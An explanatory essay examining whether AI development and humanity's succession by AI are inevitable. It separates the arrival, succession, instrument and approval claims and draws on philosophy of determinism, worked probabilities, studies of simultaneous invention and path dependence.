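# Are Humans the Creators of AI or the Instruments of a Larger Process?

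## The claim and what "inevitable" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is made by particular people, including the researchers who design the systems, the investors who pay for them and the governments that permit them. Some writers, engineers and company heads nevertheless hold that these people do not really decide whether AI gets built. They believe that a larger process, which they describe variously as evolution, technical progress or competition, is producing AI through them, and that others would take over if these people stopped. Many add that AI will eventually replace humanity as the most powerful thing on Earth. The idea is older than the electronic computer. It bears on whether a law or treaty could change the course of AI and whether its builders are responsible for the results. Much of the disagreement is about the word "inevitable", which different speakers use to mean quite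 different things.

### Butler, Musk and Sutton

An early version of the claim comes from the English writer Samuel Butler, who read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day, and asked where such rapid development was heading. He argued that machines were steadily gaining a power of self-regulation that would one day do for them what intellect had done for people. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they would probably live better than in their present wild state, since the machines would still need humans to feed, repair and reproduce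 them. Butler gave no date but thought that no philosophic mind could doubt the result.

Butler ends the letter by calling for immediate war to the death on every machine of every sort and a return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that our servitude has already begun and that we have come to accept it.

It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. Parts are plainly comic. A footnote presents the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, left over from the broad flat base on which older pipes rested. Elsewhere Butler remarks that nothing would please mankind more than a fertile union between two steam engines, though he expects their courtship to be a long way off. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, records that commentators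 disagree over whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. In a second letter to The Press, in 1865, Butler took a nearly opposite view, describing machines as extensions of the human body, and he returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The 1863 letter is therefore better evidence of how early someone worked out the argument than of what Butler believed.

The joke still raises a real difficulty. If the machines were going to win whatever people did, a war on them would be pointless, and if the war could succeed, their victory was not certain. Butler avoids the difficulty by suggesting that people could once have won the war and perhaps no longer can, which is a claim about who could have prevented the machines' victory, and when.

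Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, expressed the idea by comparing humans to a bootloader, a small program that runs when a computer starts, prepares it for the operating system, and then hands over and does nothing more. Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts that Musk wrote on Twitter on 3 August 2014 that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. (Superintelligence is AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task.) On 2 April 2025 he repeated the thought without the "unfortunately". In this metaphor, humanity is indispensable for a short while and has no part to play once the larger system is running. A bootloader may remain on the computer after it has run, so the metaphor allows for human survival, but not for human control.

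Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he considers "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable.

### Four claims in one

Statements like these run together several claims that can stand or fall separately:

- The arrival claim: people will build AI that matches or exceeds humans, whatever we choose.
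- The succession claim: such AI, or people augmented by it, will replace present humanity as the holder of most power.
- The instrument claim: the people who build AI are means by which a larger process produces it.
- The approval claim: the succession is good, and people should welcome it.

A person can accept the arrival claim and reject the succession claim. Arena describes AI optimists who expect superintelligence to exist only to serve human ends, such as curing diseases and settling other worlds. Such an optimist may think superintelligence is inevitable and still deny that it will take power from anyone.

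The succession claim also doesn't imply the instrument claim. A critic could expect a handful of companies to lose control of their AI systems through haste, and expect those systems to end up with most of the power. She would accept the succession claim, but she would blame certain executives and see no need to posit a larger process that worked through them.

Musk has kept the instrument claim while changing his mind about the approval claim. In 2014 he described humanity's role as that of a bootloader and regretted it. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) reports that by early October 2026 he was writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also treats the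 post as a recasting of his old warning. The approval claim therefore cannot simply follow from the instrument claim.

Finally, someone can approve of the succession without believing it is inevitable. According to *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a report in the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist, Musk believes that nobody can stop AI and that nobody should press a stop button even if there were one. He expects people to lose control of AI within about ten years, compares the future relationship to the one between humans and chimpanzees, and thinks the most likely result is extraordinary abundance for everyone. His remark about the button concerns a world in which AI can be stopped and the arrival claim is therefore false. Someone could agree with the remark and also think that AI can be stopped. That person would have more reason to work for the succession, because it might not happen.

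### Inevitable for whom, and over what period

Here, an outcome O is inevitable for an agent A over a period T if O occurs within T no matter which available option A chooses. The agent may be a person, a company, a state or any group of these. A claim of inevitability is incomplete unless it specifies O, A and T, and most public statements leave out at least one.

On 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced an as yet unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. People who disagree about whether superintelligence has already arrived are making different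 claims when they call it inevitable. Even if Musk were right, its arrival would not show that it was inevitable, because other choices might have prevented it.

The choice of agent makes a larger difference. Suppose a motion passes by ninety votes to ten. No single voter could have defeated it, so for each of them, given how the others voted, its passage was inevitable. It was not inevitable for the majority as a group, because any forty-one of the ninety could have defeated it by voting the other way. Whatever is inevitable for a group is inevitable for every member, since the group's options include every combination of its members' options, but the reverse does not hold. The "we" in "whatever we choose" obscures this difference. International Business Times UK's *'No Way to Stop It'* quotes Musk as telling The Economist that he "can't see any way to really stop" the momentum of AI and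 robots. This is easy to believe as a statement about what one man can do, even a very rich one. Extending it to the large companies and governments acting together would take a separate argument.

Whether something is inevitable depends on the period considered. Death is inevitable for everyone over the next two centuries, but for very few people over the next week. Likewise, "AI will come eventually" and "AI will come by 2030" need different evidence, and a person who can do nothing about whether AI comes eventually may be able to do a good deal about whether it comes by 2030.

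### Determinism and fatalism

Causal determinism is the thesis that earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, including human choices. Fatalism is the thesis that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. People can easily move from determinism to fatalism, because if causes have already fixed everything, our decisions can seem to make no difference.

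Ancient philosophers called a version of this reasoning the Lazy Argument. Critics used it against the Stoics, who held that an unbroken chain of causes runs through all events. The University of Vermont's *CLAS 196/PHIL 196*, a set of course notes, presents it as advice to a sick person. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to any effort, so if the argument worked, it would show that all effort is pointless.

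The mistake is in the words "whether you call a doctor or not". Determinism implies that only one course of events will take place, which may well be one in which you call the doctor, she prescribes the right drug, and you recover because of it. It implies nothing about what would have happened if you had not called. Chrysippus, the leading Stoic of the third century BC, answered that some outcomes are fated together with the actions that bring them about, and he distinguished them from "simple" outcomes, which come whatever the person does. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, observes that Cicero, who reports this answer, chose a poor example of a simple outcome, that Socrates will die on a certain day. Socrates' actions affect when he dies but not whether he eventually dies, so in the terms above his death is inevitable for him over a long enough period,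 but its date is not. Scholars still disagree about whether Chrysippus' reply fully works. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds most of the attacks that Alexander, a later Aristotelian, made on the Stoics unconvincing, but defends one version of the Lazy Argument as a fair objection.

A chess program shows how a choice can be fixed in advance and still affect what happens. Given the same position and settings, a simple program always plays the same move. It chooses that move by comparing the alternatives, and if a programmer removes the comparison, the program plays worse. The comparison is therefore one of the causes of the move. If determinism is true, human deliberation is a cause in the same way. A government that weighs a ban on a technology and then passes it has changed what happens, even if a being who knew every earlier fact could have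 predicted the vote.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates causation from control. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. Physical causes act on both a cannonball and a radio-controlled aircraft, but nobody controls the cannonball after it leaves the gun, whereas a pilot can correct the aircraft's course all the way to the ground. In an earlier book, *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett coined the word "evitability" for an agent's ability to foresee likely consequences and avoid unwelcome ones, and argued that agents could have this ability in a deterministic universe. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and inevitability*, examines that argument closely and critically.

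The word "open" in the definition is disputable. If earlier causes fix what A will choose, perhaps only one option was ever open to A, and then whatever happens is inevitable for everybody. A defender of Dennett can answer that an option is open to A if A would carry it out after choosing it. Philosophers who think determinism is incompatible with freedom have long found that kind of answer too weak. Their stricter reading would not support the arrival claim, however, because it would make whatever happens inevitable, including a worldwide ban on AI if states agreed to one. It therefore gives no reason to expect AI to be built rather than banned.

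Some arguments for fatalism don't rely on causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* traces several to the principle of bivalence, the rule that every statement is either true or false. By this rule, "superintelligence will exist in 2040" is either true or false now. The fatalist argues that if it is true, nobody can do anything about it. But it may be true because of what people will do before 2040, in which case its truth depends on their choices and does not make those choices pointless.

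Inevitability does not require determinism. A ball dropped through a board of pegs bounces left or right at random, but it reaches the bottom whichever path it takes. To show that AI is inevitable, one would have to show that the other courses history could have taken also lead to AI, and general claims about cause and effect do not show that.

### Probable, possible and inevitable

A woman who has walked to work every day for ten years will very probably walk tomorrow, but her walk is not inevitable for her, because she could stay at home. The high probability already includes a guess about what she will choose. An outcome can also be inevitable for someone who thinks it very improbable. Suppose the lottery draw took place last night, and a ticket-holder who has not yet looked at the result puts his chance of having won at one in several million. If he did win, nothing he can do this morning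 will change that.

Predictions about AI usually include similar guesses about choices. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in a post that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reproduces the post at length. Wang also attacked a "particular form of lazy thinking", which Giella (2026) explains in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* as the portrayal of superintelligence as inevitable. The two statements are consistent because Wang is forecasting where the present course leads. He calls that course the "default path" and believes the whole industry could take a different one. He also opposes a "handover" of society to AI and thinks a future with more human agency is possible,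 so he accepts neither the arrival claim in its strict form nor the succession claim.

In IBM's *Meta's superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, calls progress toward superintelligence inevitable "with enough capital, data and incentive misalignment". Because this depends on capital, the outcome is inevitable only for those who cannot cut off the capital.

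The researcher danah boyd recommends talking about technology in probabilities. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), she objects to the pattern "if we do x, then y is inevitable", which she finds as often among critics of technology as among its promoters. (Her "deterministic thinking" is a habit of prediction, not causal determinism.) She thinks some futures are more likely than others. A new bridge or a course of chemotherapy makes some futures easier to reach and others harder, by amounts that depend on the city or the patient. So we can say that AI is very likely to arrive and still ask how much a particular law would lower the likelihood.

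Some writers start from the weaker premise that AI is possible and conclude that it is inevitable. Arena's essay argues that brains are physical objects, that some other physical system could therefore do what they do, and that humans, given enough time, should find out how to build it. The last step assumes that people keep looking, but people don't pursue everything that is possible. For example, no one has dug a railway tunnel under the Bering Strait, though engineers presumably could.

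Even an endless search may fail. If the chance of discovery in each decade stays above some fixed figure, however small, the total chance approaches 100% over time. But suppose the chance is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, perhaps because funding dries up or states impose stricter controls. Then the total never rises above about 19%, however long anyone waits. The discovery is possible in both cases, but the effort is sustained only in the first.

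### Ten developers

For example, imagine that ten developers are trying to build the same system, and each has a 30% chance of succeeding within a given period. The chances are independent, meaning that one developer's success or failure doesn't affect the others' chances. Each has a 70% chance of failing, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 97.2%.

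Now one developer withdraws. The chance that at least one of the remaining nine succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96.0%. Giving up her whole project has lowered the chance of the outcome by only 1.2 percentage points. This is the chance that she would have succeeded while all the others failed (0.3 × 0.7⁹), the only case in which her withdrawal changes the outcome. The familiar excuse that somebody else would build it anyway is persuasive because this number is so small.

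Suppose instead that all ten enter an agreement, say on limits to computing power, that cuts each developer's chance to 5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%.

Nothing here is strictly inevitable for anyone, since no probability reaches 100%. Inevitability can instead be measured by degree, as the probability of the outcome under the option that makes it least likely. For a single developer, who must take the other nine's behavior as given, that probability is 96.0%, so the system is nearly inevitable. It is far from inevitable for the ten together, who can reduce the probability to 40.1% or lower, and to zero if they can all stop.

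One reply to Wang's post concerned this gap. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China to make the halt international. Meta could withdraw on its own, but a negotiated halt would involve several companies and at least two governments. It is an option only if they could agree to it, verify it and enforce it, which the arithmetic cannot show.

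Independence is also a strong assumption, because developers share methods, suppliers and published research. Suppose they all depend on one method that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each developer has a 60% chance of success; otherwise, they all fail. Each developer's overall chance is still 30%, but the combined figures change a great deal.

| What the developers do | Independent chances | One shared method |
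|---|---|---|
| All ten carry on | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| One withdraws | 96.0% | 50.0% |
| An agreement cuts each chance to 5% | 40.1% | 32.6% |

The outcome is now no more likely than a coin toss, yet one developer's withdrawal matters even less than before, lowering the chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If the method works, the other nine developers will almost certainly discover that it does. So even when one developer can hardly affect whether an outcome happens, it may well never happen.

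Developers' decisions can be linked, as well as their chances. If one developer's withdrawal persuades four others to leave, five remain, and the figure falls to 83.2% if their chances are independent. The first developer can therefore lower the figure by much more than the 1.2 points that her withdrawal alone would remove.

Newcomers can offset departures. If an equally able newcomer replaces everyone who leaves, the chance that somebody succeeds stays at 97.2% however many leave. Newcomers also weaken an agreement that binds only the original ten developers. If those ten keep to their 5% each while five outsiders start work at 30% each, the chance that somebody succeeds rises back to 89.9%. Even without outsiders, an agreement that holds each developer to 5% in every period leaves a 92.3% chance that at least one has succeeded by the end of the fifth. Such an agreement makes the system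 less likely than not to be built in a single period, but over five periods it mostly delays the system, which may still matter a great deal to people who need the time.

The best evidence on how quickly replacements appear is the record of how often inventors have independently arrived at the same device.

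## Simultaneous invention and the fixed order of technologies

On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers describing a telephone at the US patent office. Bell got the patent, but if he had never been born, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Many similar cases have persuaded some writers that technologies arrive in a nearly fixed order, whoever happens to invent them. Their argument has four steps:

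1. Every technology needs certain earlier ones, so technologies cannot come in just any order.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, several people usually find the new technology soon and independently.
3. Societies that have no contact with one another converge on the same technologies.
4. Individual choices therefore make hardly any difference to which technologies people end up with.

If the argument works, it supports the arrival claim, because AI would be one more technology in the order.

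### Heilbroner, Kelly and Mechanize

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", on which the steam mill follows the hand mill, nuclear power follows electricity, and no society can skip a stage. He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a common frontier of knowledge. Great leaps are rare; nobody in 1700, for example, tried to extract power from the atom. Finally, Heilbroner thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead, which would be hard if it developed haphazardly.

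He also explained why there should be an order. Steam engine makers have to know how steam behaves and be able to cast large iron cylinders accurately. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but it was a toy. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes specialized firms and a large stock of capital.

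Heilbroner thought his evidence made a fixed order of technologies plausible but did not prove it, and he knew of no empirical studies of the question. The order applies only to societies that want to develop productive technology, and many have not wanted to. Society also affects which technologies people adopt. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but the system succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labor was expensive. Heilbroner believed that technology in turn shapes how people work, but he doubted that it determines whether a country is capitalist or socialist. Above all, he saw technological determinism as a problem of one historical period, in which markets and science drive technology forward while public control of it remains weak. He expected the problem to last only until that control became much stronger.

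Kevin Kelly argues in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), that the fixed order of technologies applies to general concepts, not particular designs. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament, wiring and base. Kelly concludes that the electric light bulb was inevitable but that no particular design was.

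Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept teams of nuclear scientists from sharing their work. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, three of them American and the others French, German and Soviet, had independently derived the same formula for the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. Their versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis. Four teams treated the formula as purely theoretical. The other two used it in experiments, and one of them built a bomb. Someone was almost bound to find the formula, but its discovery did not determine who would use it.

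Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) allow for less variation in *The future of AI is already written*. They believe that people will end up with much the same technologies, in much the same order and by much the same methods, whatever anyone now chooses. They compare civilization to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can slow the stream but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

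Barnett and colleagues call the network of dependencies among technologies the "tech tree" and hold that people discover it rather than design it. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes an attempt to draw such a tree for real history, placing the major innovations on a timeline and showing the connections between them.

### Many possible orders

Almost everyone accepts that some technologies must come before others. No one could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. The microscope also needs lenses, but neither instrument needs the other, so either could have come first. Mathematicians call this a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs and leaves others open. If ten technologies all depend on one earlier technology but not on each other, they can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 different sequences.

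In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago objects that people at a given level of technology can choose what to work on first. He points out that no one needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that tools for defending computers need not come after tools for attacking them. The order can matter a great deal to anyone who is attacked before the defenses exist.

Barnett and colleagues add that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Heilbroner's own evidence is in tension with this claim. He quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting. He takes such clusters as a sign that invention is not random, but they are also a sign that one need can have many solutions.

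### How common multiples are

A "multiple" is a discovery or invention that two or more people make independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. In 1922, according to Heleo, they published a list of 148 and remarked that further research could extend it considerably. They found six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and wrote, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases by 1961. He concluded that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

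Lists like these cannot show how common multiples are, because nobody knows the total number of discoveries. The 148 cases could be most of the important discoveries in five centuries or a tiny fraction of them. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* makes this objection and reviews studies that start from a whole population of ideas.

One such population exists in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit almost every structure in a shared database, usually before publication. Using this database, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had separate teams working on them. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of academics said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles the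 figure to about 2.5% for a whole project.

His estimates for patents vary more. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding to decide who had invented something first if two inventors applied to patent it. Such proceedings involved about 0.02% of applications. Clancy also derives a much higher figure from later rejections. About 14% of a large sample of patents later served as grounds for rejecting someone else's application as not new, and at most 57% of such rejections defeated the whole application. Multiplying the two gives roughly 8% of patents reinvented over a decade. Clancy presents this as a rough upper bound and hesitates to put much weight on it. The figure would be too high if some later applicants copied the earlier patent, and too low if other inventors found the earlier patent in a search and never applied.

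In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) looked only at major inventions, about 190 of them dating from 1800 to 1970, which he took from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He searched the history of each for rivals, counting anyone who had described a workable mechanism, made a serious attempt, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He tried to leave out copies, such as the rubber process that Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

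| What the researchers counted | Source | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey | Clancy | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Clancy | 2.9% |
| US patent applications in priority proceedings | Clancy | 0.02% |
| US patents reinvented within ten years | Clancy | up to about 8% |
| Major inventions with any kind of rival effort | Potter | 55% |
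| Major inventions with several successes or near-successes | Potter | 38% |

Potter's rates are much higher partly because he counted failed attempts and descriptions. Historians have also searched much harder for Edison's rivals than for those of an ordinary patent holder. But even Potter's narrower figure of 38% is far above any of Clancy's, and the most likely reason is that important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

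This difference has a large effect over time. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that major ideas would be found without their original discoverers, but minor ones might not be. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter's list includes such inventions as well as ones everyone was already seeking, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. He calls this only weak evidence against the worry, because he did not separate the two groups.

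Kelly relies on another statistical pattern, from the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases and counted how many had two finders, three finders and so on. The counts fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are nearly interchangeable. But if an idea gets an average of μ finders in some period, the same distribution gives a probability of e^(−μ) that it gets none. With an average of one finder, about 37% of ideas go unfound, 37% have a single finder and 26% are multiples. An average of about 1.4 finders would match Potter's 55%, but about a quarter of comparable inventions would still go unfound in that period. These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that every invention is equally easy to find and ignore people who give up once a rival has published. But they show that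 multiples can be common even when many possible inventions are missed. A list of multiples cannot show how many were missed, because it includes only inventions that someone made.

### How long inventions wait

If technologies appear as soon as their prerequisites exist, few inventions should arrive long after they become possible. Potter, with help from the AI model Claude, has also studied these delays across a wide range of inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports his finding that most of the inventions could not have come earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines appeared around 1880, so the late 1880s were the earliest feasible date, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

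A long gap between when an invention becomes technically possible and when it appears is not always surprising. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* points out that an invention also needs a market, so the wait should be counted from when both are in place.

Potter's result is good evidence for the argument's second step, but it covers only inventions that somebody eventually made. A device that became possible in 1900 and still does not exist would have one of the longest waits, but it cannot appear in the sample.

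The waits are also short only by the standards of history. Ten years may be most of the time people have to decide how to prepare for a technology. The Wright brothers were about fifteen years behind the earliest feasible date. Kelly cites an estimate by Walter Isaacson, Einstein's biographer, that without Einstein someone else would have found relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly infers that even the greatest genius gets only about ten years ahead of the inevitable.

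### Societies without contact

The separate development of technology on different continents is the closest thing we have to a repeated experiment. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that people had made independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the three regions scored 0.93, or 0.85 with the Americas included.

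Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because weaving cloth requires thread. Kelly's more telling cases, such as rock art always coming before sewing and pottery before metalwork, have no obvious mechanical reason. But the catalogue contains only inventions that all three regions made, so it cannot show how often regions failed to converge. Only 22 of the 53 also appear as independent inventions in the Americas. The other 31 may not all be failures to invent, because the first Americans may have brought some of them from Asia.

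Barnett and colleagues compare the Spanish and the Aztecs in 1519. After more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They also list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya even built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that Mesoamericans lacked animals to pull carts. Drago finds this inadequate because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

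A determinist could answer that carts would have been of little use on steep or soft ground. That may be right, but then the outcome depended on terrain and animals as well as on the state of knowledge. Heilbroner had already distinguished discovering a machine from using it as a technology, citing Hero's steam device. Mesoamericans discovered the wheel, as Europeans did, but did not put it to the same use. For AI, use matters more than discovery, since a few laboratory demonstrations would not replace anyone.

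Movable type gives a mixed result. Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, and Korean printers were casting it in metal before Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450. If Gutenberg knew nothing of Asian printing, which is uncertain, this is a case of convergence. But movable type transformed Europe after changing little in China. Chinese printers, who needed type for thousands of characters rather than a few dozen letters, mostly went on carving whole pages into wood.

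The Cold War provides a better-documented test, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Clancy cites research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran suggesting that results found on one side often went undiscovered on the other for decades. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help before learning that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy is unsure how much the two sides differed on the most important results, and notes that access to Soviet work did not clearly raise the quality of American mathematics.

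### Contingency and delay

The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a broader case for contingency. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) he distinguishes microinventions, the small improvements that people make by deliberate search, from macroinventions, radical ideas without clear precedent. He thinks that economic incentives explain microinventions fairly well, but that macroinventions depend as much on luck and individual genius as on incentives. He also stresses that a technical lead can disappear. China was ahead of Europe for centuries and fell behind after about 1400, which Mokyr attributes partly to a state that stopped encouraging new technology.

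Potter found that rivals were at work on more than half of a list of major inventions, which suggests that genius matters less than Mokyr thought. The counts do not address Mokyr's point about China, because simultaneous inventions show how inventors behave in societies that already support invention, and he is asking why some societies support it and others stop.

Determinists reply that in such cases the technology was delayed, not prevented. Europeans industrialized even though the Chinese had not, and the Chinese did so later. Barnett and colleagues make the same argument about human cloning. They accept that nobody has developed it, but point out that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage.

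Drago objects that this position cannot be falsified. If a technology is missing, its defenders can always say that it will come later or that it was never decisively useful. The objection succeeds against a claim with no time limit, since no amount of waiting could refute it. But the claim that important technologies usually appear within a few decades of becoming possible can be tested. Potter could have found that most inventions came centuries late, and he did not. Anyone who falls back on this narrower claim, however, has to accept that a technology could be delayed by several decades, which would decide whether most people now alive ever see it.

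The fourth step has a further weakness, even if the first three hold without exception. Gray's work shows that Bell could not have prevented the telephone by giving up, but it leaves open whether Bell, Gray and everyone else working on the problem could have prevented it together, because they never tried. Multiples are evidence about what happens when one inventor drops out and the others carry on, as with the single developer who withdraws from a field of ten. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related criticism of the Mechanize essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but argues that this could change, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. Barnett and colleagues point to states that tried to restrict a powerful technology and failed, with nuclear weapons as the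 main example. That evidence bears on the fourth step much more directly than the telephone does.

The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago thinks that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit. But recruiting is compatible with that belief, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten the outcome, and they want it to come sooner. The advertisement does show that they regard the timing as open to choice.

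### GPT-4 and backpropagation

Barnett and colleagues apply the argument to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They estimate that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, based on the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later.

But computing power was not the only prerequisite, and its growth depended partly on human decisions. Nvidia's sales rose partly because companies had decided to build AI. Drago lists other decisions that sped up the technology. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, although he doubts that this was the most profitable course. Wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. A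 determinist can answer that others would soon have made similar decisions. The two-year wait is equally consistent with that answer and with the view that an unusual run of choices produced both the chips and the model early.

Other companies matched GPT-4 within about a year, which suggests that OpenAI was replaceable by then. But these companies did not invent the technology independently, because they had read the same research, hired from the same small group of people and seen that the method worked.

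Backpropagation is an older example that comes closer to a true multiple. It calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust that connection. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed that use in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each worked out versions in the mid-1980s, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method widely known.

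Researchers would therefore very probably have had backpropagation without any one of these people. But more than ten years passed between Werbos's thesis and the method's wide adoption, so even a repeated discovery can have little effect until enough people are interested and have the computers to use it. The example also doesn't show that human-level AI is inevitable, since that may require methods nobody has found yet. The rediscoverers all worked in a few rich countries where universities and companies paid for computing research. They could replace one another because that support continued, and we can't infer from their number how many would have remained if it had stopped.

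## Path dependence and lock-in

Inventors may find nearly everything that is possible, but people don't use all of it. When several technologies could do the same job, one often takes almost the whole market, and small early events can decide which one. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. Lock-in occurs when switching from the winning technology becomes too expensive or difficult for its users, even if a better one exists.

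Path dependence is nearly the opposite of inevitability, though people often confuse the two because a technology that everybody depends on seems to have no alternative. A path-dependent process has many possible outcomes at the start and few at the end. A technology that nobody could have displaced after 1900 may have been one of several possible winners in 1880, so its present dominance is not evidence that it was bound to win.

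### How a lead grows

With economies of scale, each unit gets cheaper as output rises. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of road and rail freight that start with similar costs. A new industrial region or a well-timed lobbying effort might shift more freight to rail. Rail's cost per unit then falls, and more customers switch to it.

Learning can also lock in a technology, because engineers improve the designs they build most often. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, cites Robin Cowan's research on the light-water reactor, the dominant design for civilian nuclear power. Engineers adapted it from submarine reactors during the Cold War, when demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology mattered more than finding the most efficient design. Their growing experience then made it the sensible choice for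 each new plant. Cowan thinks other designs might have turned out better with equal development.

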